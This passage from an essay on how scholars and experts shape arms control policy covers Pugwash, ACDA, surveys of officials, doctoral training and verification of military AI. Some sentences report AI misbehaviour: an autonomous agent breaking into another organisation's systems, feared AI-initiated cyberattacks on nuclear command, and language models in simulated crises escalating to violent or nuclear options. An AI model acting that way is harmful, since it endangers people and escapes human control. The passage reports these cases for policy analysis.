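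The 1963 hotline is weaker evidence of the scholars' influence. The Harvard Crimson reported that Walt Rostow and Henry Rowen, both officials at the time, persuaded an American negotiator to propose it after prodding from Harvard's Center for International Affairs. Much of the article's evidence comes from Schelling, who belonged to the center. Someone would almost certainly have suggested a faster link without the scholars, because a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, had been campaigning publicly for a hotline since 1960, and some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

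Influential ideas can also do harm if officials keep using them after conditions change. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) argues that the Cambridge framework has become "more of a hindrance than a help" because it encourages officials to treat arms control as a technical way to make deterrence more stable, and to neglect the politics of ratification and relations between governments. If this is right, the community's success in the 1960s is one reason American arms control later had trouble.

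### Scientists who met across the Cold War

The Pugwash Conferences, named after the Canadian village where they began in 1957, brought Western and Soviet scientists together to discuss nuclear dangers in private. Participants attended as individuals and could try out ideas that no diplomat could yet propose. Some of them also advised their governments.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Soviet records and interviews to study how such contacts affected Soviet policy. He found that the effect depended on how the Soviet Union was governed. Few people could reach the top leaders, so foreign ideas usually had little influence on policy. But if a scientist with access persuaded the general secretary, policy could change almost at once because nobody could block the change. After the political system opened up, more people could reach the leaders, but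 the leaders had more trouble carrying out their decisions.

The INF Treaty is an example. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev refused to eliminate medium-range missiles unless the United States also limited its space-based missile defence programme. Soviet physicists with contacts among their American counterparts had been arguing that the programme would not work and that the Soviet Union could counter it cheaply. At an international forum in Moscow in February 1987, Sakharov urged the government to drop the condition. Two weeks later Gorbachev dropped it for medium-range missiles.

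The timing suggests that the scientists influenced Gorbachev, but Alexander Yakovlev, a close political adviser, gave him the same advice in a memo that month. Gorbachev also badly needed an agreement, and might well have dropped the condition without the scientists, though perhaps later. Their technical argument made it easier to tell the military that the concession was safe.

The United States and China now have similar contacts. In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts urged both governments to prepare for cases in which an AI system starts a military cyberattack or disrupts the network that commands nuclear forces, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Leaders might then have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. The experts belong to a dialogue whose work helps inform official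 talks. That month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The experts may have influenced this decision, but officials could already have been planning the channel, and only records of their preparations could settle the question.

### Scholars in government

Goodby, a former American diplomat, recounts that Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) on September 26, 1961, at the Kennedy administration's request. The agency gave arms control specialists permanent jobs and a voice in disputes with the Pentagon and the State Department.

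The agency's work on the NPT shows what that voice could achieve. In the mid-1960s many State Department officials favoured a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, which would have given West Germany a share in nuclear operations. The Soviet Union would not accept a nonproliferation treaty that allowed the fleet. ACDA's director, William Foster, argued that the treaty mattered more than the fleet. But according to Cameron, Washington and Moscow compromised only in the second half of 1966, after China had carried out further tests and India seemed to be moving towards a bomb. ACDA kept the treaty on the agenda until events made the president receptive, and without the agency he would have had fewer people ready with a draft.

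Political opponents can also easily punish a specialised agency. Senator Henry Jackson thought SALT I had favoured the Soviet Union, and under pressure from him and his allies the Nixon administration replaced most of ACDA's senior staff in 1973 and 1974. The new director was Fred Iklé, the RAND analyst who had asked what would happen after a violation was detected. Scholarship still reached government through him, but it came from a more sceptical school of thought. The agency closed in 1999, and its staff of about 250 moved into the State Department.

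Jane Vaynman's career is a recent example. According to the Nuclear Security Working Group, she was a senior adviser in the State Department's arms control bureau from 2022 to 2024. Her article on how new technology affects monitoring had won a prize in 2021 (Horns of a Dilemma podcast, 2021), so she already had a developed view of which inspections rivals can tolerate. While she was there, Russia suspended New START and the United States signed no new arms control treaty with a rival. Her research may have improved internal advice, but no public decision can be traced to it. Without her, another qualified person would have filled the post, so the effect of her training is the difference between her advice and that person's.

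### What officials say they use

One way to find out whether research matters is to ask officials, as Avey and Desch (2013) did in *2011 Policymaker Survey*. They tried to contact 915 current and former national security officials who had served under George H. W. Bush, Bill Clinton and George W. Bush, including people from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, signed the invitation, and 234 officials completed the survey. Their average age was 59, and 44 per cent had held posts that require Senate confirmation.

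The Teaching, Research and International Policy project at the College of William & Mary ran a second survey in 2017 and early 2018. It had 625 respondents and, unlike the first, included officials who worked on trade and development (TRIP 2018). Both surveys asked how useful different kinds of research are to policymakers.

| Kind of research | "Very useful", 2011 | "Very useful", 2017 |
|---|---|---|
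| Area studies (2017: with ethnography) | 66% | 48% |
| Contemporary case studies | 60% | 53% |
| Historical case studies | 54% | 40% |
| Policy analysis | 53% | 64% |
| Quantitative analysis | 18% | 36% |
| Theoretical analysis | 5% | 7% |
| Formal models | 4% | 10% |

A change in who answered could account for much of the rise in these figures, so they do not show that officials came to like statistics between the two surveys. The second survey included trade and development officials, and *Does Social Science Inform Foreign Policy*, an article based on it, found important differences between them and national security officials.

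Much of arms control theory began as game theory, but in 2011, 59 per cent of officials rated formal models as not very useful or not useful at all. Yet 99 per cent knew the theory of mutual assured destruction, which holds that two countries are less likely to fight if each can retaliate after an attack, and 56 per cent said it influenced their work. When Avey and Desch asked for examples of useful research, several officials named Schelling. One of them praised his game theory, while another official called much game theory "of questionable relevance".

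Officials apparently use models' conclusions without reading the models. The transparency–security trade-off could spread the same way, since an official can understand it from one sentence, but that sentence leaves out the model's assumptions. An official who remembers only that inspections expose secrets may reject an inspection plan that the full model would support.

Most officials say research affects their work indirectly. In 2011, 69 per cent of those who used its arguments said it provided intellectual background, and only 13 per cent said it applied directly. In 2017, officials' main complaint was lack of time, which 56 per cent called a very significant obstacle for their colleagues. Work that was too abstract came second, at 45 per cent, while only 11 per cent considered overly quantitative work a very significant obstacle.

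In an experiment that was also part of the 2017 survey, officials said whether they would be more likely to support an unnamed policy if a given share of international relations experts thought it would benefit the United States. When the share was 52 per cent, 27 per cent of officials said yes. At 74 per cent agreement, 56 per cent said yes, and at 93 per cent agreement, 77 per cent did. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the question was hypothetical, and an unnamed policy lacks the opponents that a treaty has.

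### How far to trust the answers

About three-quarters of the 915 officials whom Avey and Desch tried to survey did not respond, and those who did were probably more interested in research than those who did not. Of the respondents, 19 per cent, or about 41 people, said they related social science arguments to their work every day. If none of the non-respondents did, the share among all 915 would be under 5 per cent.

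The problem got worse in later surveys. For the *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report*, Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues (2023) contacted 3,579 officials and got answers from 291, or 8 per cent. Of those who answered, 38 per cent had held a university or college position, which may have made them more sympathetic to scholars. Even so, only 20 per cent listed academic work among their three main sources of information about international affairs, while 48 per cent listed internet news.

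Good Authority's *Measuring what policymakers want from academics* points out another gap in the 2011 survey. The respondents were mostly senior and from the Defense Department, but junior staff across the government often do the reading. If a junior analyst puts a scholar's idea in a memo, the minister or general who acts on it may never know where it came from. The surveys could therefore understate scholars' influence, though they could also overstate it because officials want to look well read.

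Self-reports also cannot show what would have happened otherwise. An official who says that a theory influenced her work may only have found in it a good way to express what she already believed.

### What a doctorate teaches

Most arms control scholars take a doctorate in political science or history, though some come from physics or engineering. An American doctorate in political science usually takes about six years, with the first two or so spent on courses and examinations and the rest on a dissertation. British doctorates take three to four years because students usually start with a master's degree and take fewer courses.

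Students learn several ways to test a claim about why states cooperate. Building a formal model forces them to write down assumptions they could leave unstated in an essay, such as that a government can deliver the reward it promises. In archives, they learn to give more weight to what officials told each other in private than to what they told the public. When they build a treaty dataset, they have to decide what counts as an agreement, and a loose definition can produce a false pattern. Interviews fill gaps in the documents, but former negotiators tend to remember their own role too favorably.

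They also need enough science to follow a technical dispute. A political scientist should know that every seismic network has a detection limit, even if they can't design a seismometer, and should notice when somebody presents a choice about acceptable risk as a measurement.

Dissertations often combine fields that are rarely studied together. One fellow's project in the Stanton Foundation's *Nuclear Weapons Policies and Strategies* (2023) draws on research into why armed forces innovate and how technology develops. The fellow suggests, for example, that developers may emphasise a weapon's new capability to encourage a change in strategy.

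Many scholars spend a year or two on a fellowship between the doctorate and a permanent post. Vaynman, who has a doctorate from Harvard, held a Stanton fellowship at the Council on Foreign Relations and a Fulbright fellowship at the Carnegie Moscow Center. She taught at George Washington University and Temple University, and is now an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins. Other graduates go to think tanks, national laboratories, the IAEA or government. The Council on Foreign Relations also offers a fellowship that places scholars in government for a year.

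Universities do not always reward the research that governments want. The officials in the 2011 survey were sceptical of much academic work because they found it full of jargon and too focused on technique, according to a summary by Avey and Desch for LSE (2014). But young scholars need to publish articles that other specialists respect, and technique helps them do so. The Stimson Center's *What the Last Century of Efforts to Bridge the Beltway/Ivory Tower Gap* describes this as puzzling, because American social scientists have believed for about a century that rigorous work would also be useful.

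The length of a doctorate is a further problem for research on AI. A student who starts in 2026 and takes six years will finish in 2032. If training keeps becoming three times as efficient each year, developers will then need about 1/700 of the computation they needed in 2026 to reach the same capability. A dissertation on where to set today's compute threshold would be out of date before the student finished it. One on why governments accept or refuse inspections would probably stay relevant for longer.

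Of the senior officials surveyed in 2011, 26 per cent had a doctorate, as did 17 per cent of those who gave their education in 2022. Half of the 2011 respondents said they had gained their most important intellectual skills through field or work experience, while 27 per cent named formal education.

### Money and staff

The field has lost both private and public money. The MacArthur Foundation, for years one of the largest private funders of nuclear policy research, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. In March 2025 the Pentagon cancelled 91 social science studies and said this would save more than $30 million in the first year. The cuts ended the Minerva programme, which Defense Secretary Robert Gates had started in 2008 to bring university research back into national security. $30 million would support 300 doctoral students for a year if each costs about $100,000 in stipend,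 tuition and research expenses.

Governments have also cut the jobs that such students might take. In July 2025 the State Department laid off about 1,350 people in Washington and merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus. That total covers the whole department, so it doesn't show how many arms control specialists left. The National Nuclear Security Administration funds much of the American research on verification technology. It dismissed up to 350 employees in February 2025, according to press reports, but reinstated nearly all of them within days. In October it sent about 1,400 employees home without pay during a government shutdown.

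Practical experience is disappearing too. New START inspections stopped in March 2020, so American inspectors hired since then have never inspected a Russian missile base under the treaty. Governments can hire analysts within months of deciding to negotiate, but inspectors who have argued with their hosts about covered warheads are retiring, and nobody is gaining the same experience.

### Short courses on AI and biology

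Several organisations now offer training that takes days instead of years. At the Alva Myrdal Centre's sprint in April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students spent two days working with the centre's treaty data. The sprint took the equivalent of about half a year's work for one person. It produced several published articles and put students in contact with practitioners. One team's scores for verification intensity had obvious weaknesses, but they were good enough to raise questions for slower research.

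In July 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian non-profit, took the first group from its AI-nuclear accelerator to the San Francisco Bay Area for five days (Mishra 2026, *On the Ground in Silicon Valley*). The programme aims to give mid-career national security professionals hands-on technical knowledge. They already have access to policy decisions, so even a small improvement in what they know could affect policy sooner than a new doctorate would.

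Such knowledge can become outdated quickly. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the institute closed a survey of national security practitioners on July 15, 2026, just before an autonomous AI agent broke into another organisation's systems. Some of the answers may have been out of date within weeks.

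Short training programmes have existed for longer in biology. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security started a part-time fellowship in 2012 for early-career professionals, including scientists, doctors and officials. The UN's disarmament office has trained young scientists from poorer countries in biosecurity diplomacy. Such training could directly help the Biological Weapons Convention, since some governments fail to submit their annual declarations for lack of trained staff.

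Neither the surveys of officials nor Wan and colleagues' account of the sprint's results measures what training achieves. Counting graduates who get government jobs would not be enough to measure it, because programmes choose ambitious people who might have got those jobs anyway. An organiser with too many good applicants could choose among them by lottery, then follow both those admitted and those turned away.

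Suppose that 60 people get places on a course and 60 do not, and that five years later 30 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second work on arms control in government. That difference could easily be due to chance. To detect it reliably, the organiser would need about 290 people in each group, or five years of such courses. The result would still only measure where people worked, not whether they gave better advice.

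### Who should lead on AI?

At the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, two researchers from an American national laboratory argued that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control research because traditional specialists lack the tools for it. Their paper, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cites a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most chose violent or nuclear options in rare cases. Those models are now old, but the point about expertise holds. If two countries signed an agreement and then relied on such models for military decisions, diplomats could not tell whether the models' decisions would comply with it.

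The paper calls on AI researchers to develop verification tools and study cooperation between adversaries. It suggests Pugwash as an example and notes a proposal that leading AI conferences could help build agreement on policy, following the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It also suggests that AI models could one day take part in epistemic communities of the kind Adler described.

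One of its proposals shows why political specialists are also needed. To avoid burdening civilian AI, the paper suggests limiting computing power only for military systems. Inspectors would then have to work out what each training run is for, which is much harder than measuring its size. This narrower rule might get more political support than a general threshold and still be impossible to check.

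Scientists have led before, with mixed results. In the summer of 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva and agreed that a network of about 170 land stations could monitor a nuclear test ban. Within months, new American data suggested that the network would confuse more small explosions with earthquakes than the experts had thought. The Soviet Union suspected a political trick and at first refused to reopen the question. The scientists' estimate had been reasonable, but their governments had treated it as final. The Group of Scientific Experts later avoided this problem by leaving governments to decide how much monitoring was enough.

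Daley makes the case for political expertise most directly, writing, "If we design only the sensor, the feedback loop will design the agreement." He argues that a cryptographic proof can limit what a rival learns but cannot determine how much risk a government should accept or who should judge ambiguous evidence.

Political specialists make technical mistakes too. Vaynman and Volpe called the obstacles to controlling AI insurmountable in 2023, before researchers had treated counting chips and inspecting software as separate problems. AI researchers have gained a kind of influence that the Cambridge scholars lacked. Shaw, Herzog and Potter point out in Arms Control Today that leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can write rules. An engineer who designs a data centre with room for monitoring equipment makes a future treaty easier without persuading any official.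 But most of these engineers work for companies that the treaty would restrict, so governments also need technical advisers with no stake in the result.

Panda and McKeon propose an exchange between nuclear and AI verification experts. They praise the technical work on AI but expect that turning it into diplomatic agreements and lasting institutions will be harder, and that people with nuclear experience can help with this. Organisers could test the idea cheaply by giving the same draft verification plan to teams of AI researchers, teams of arms control specialists and mixed teams, then having former inspectors and hackers judge which teams found the most serious flaws.
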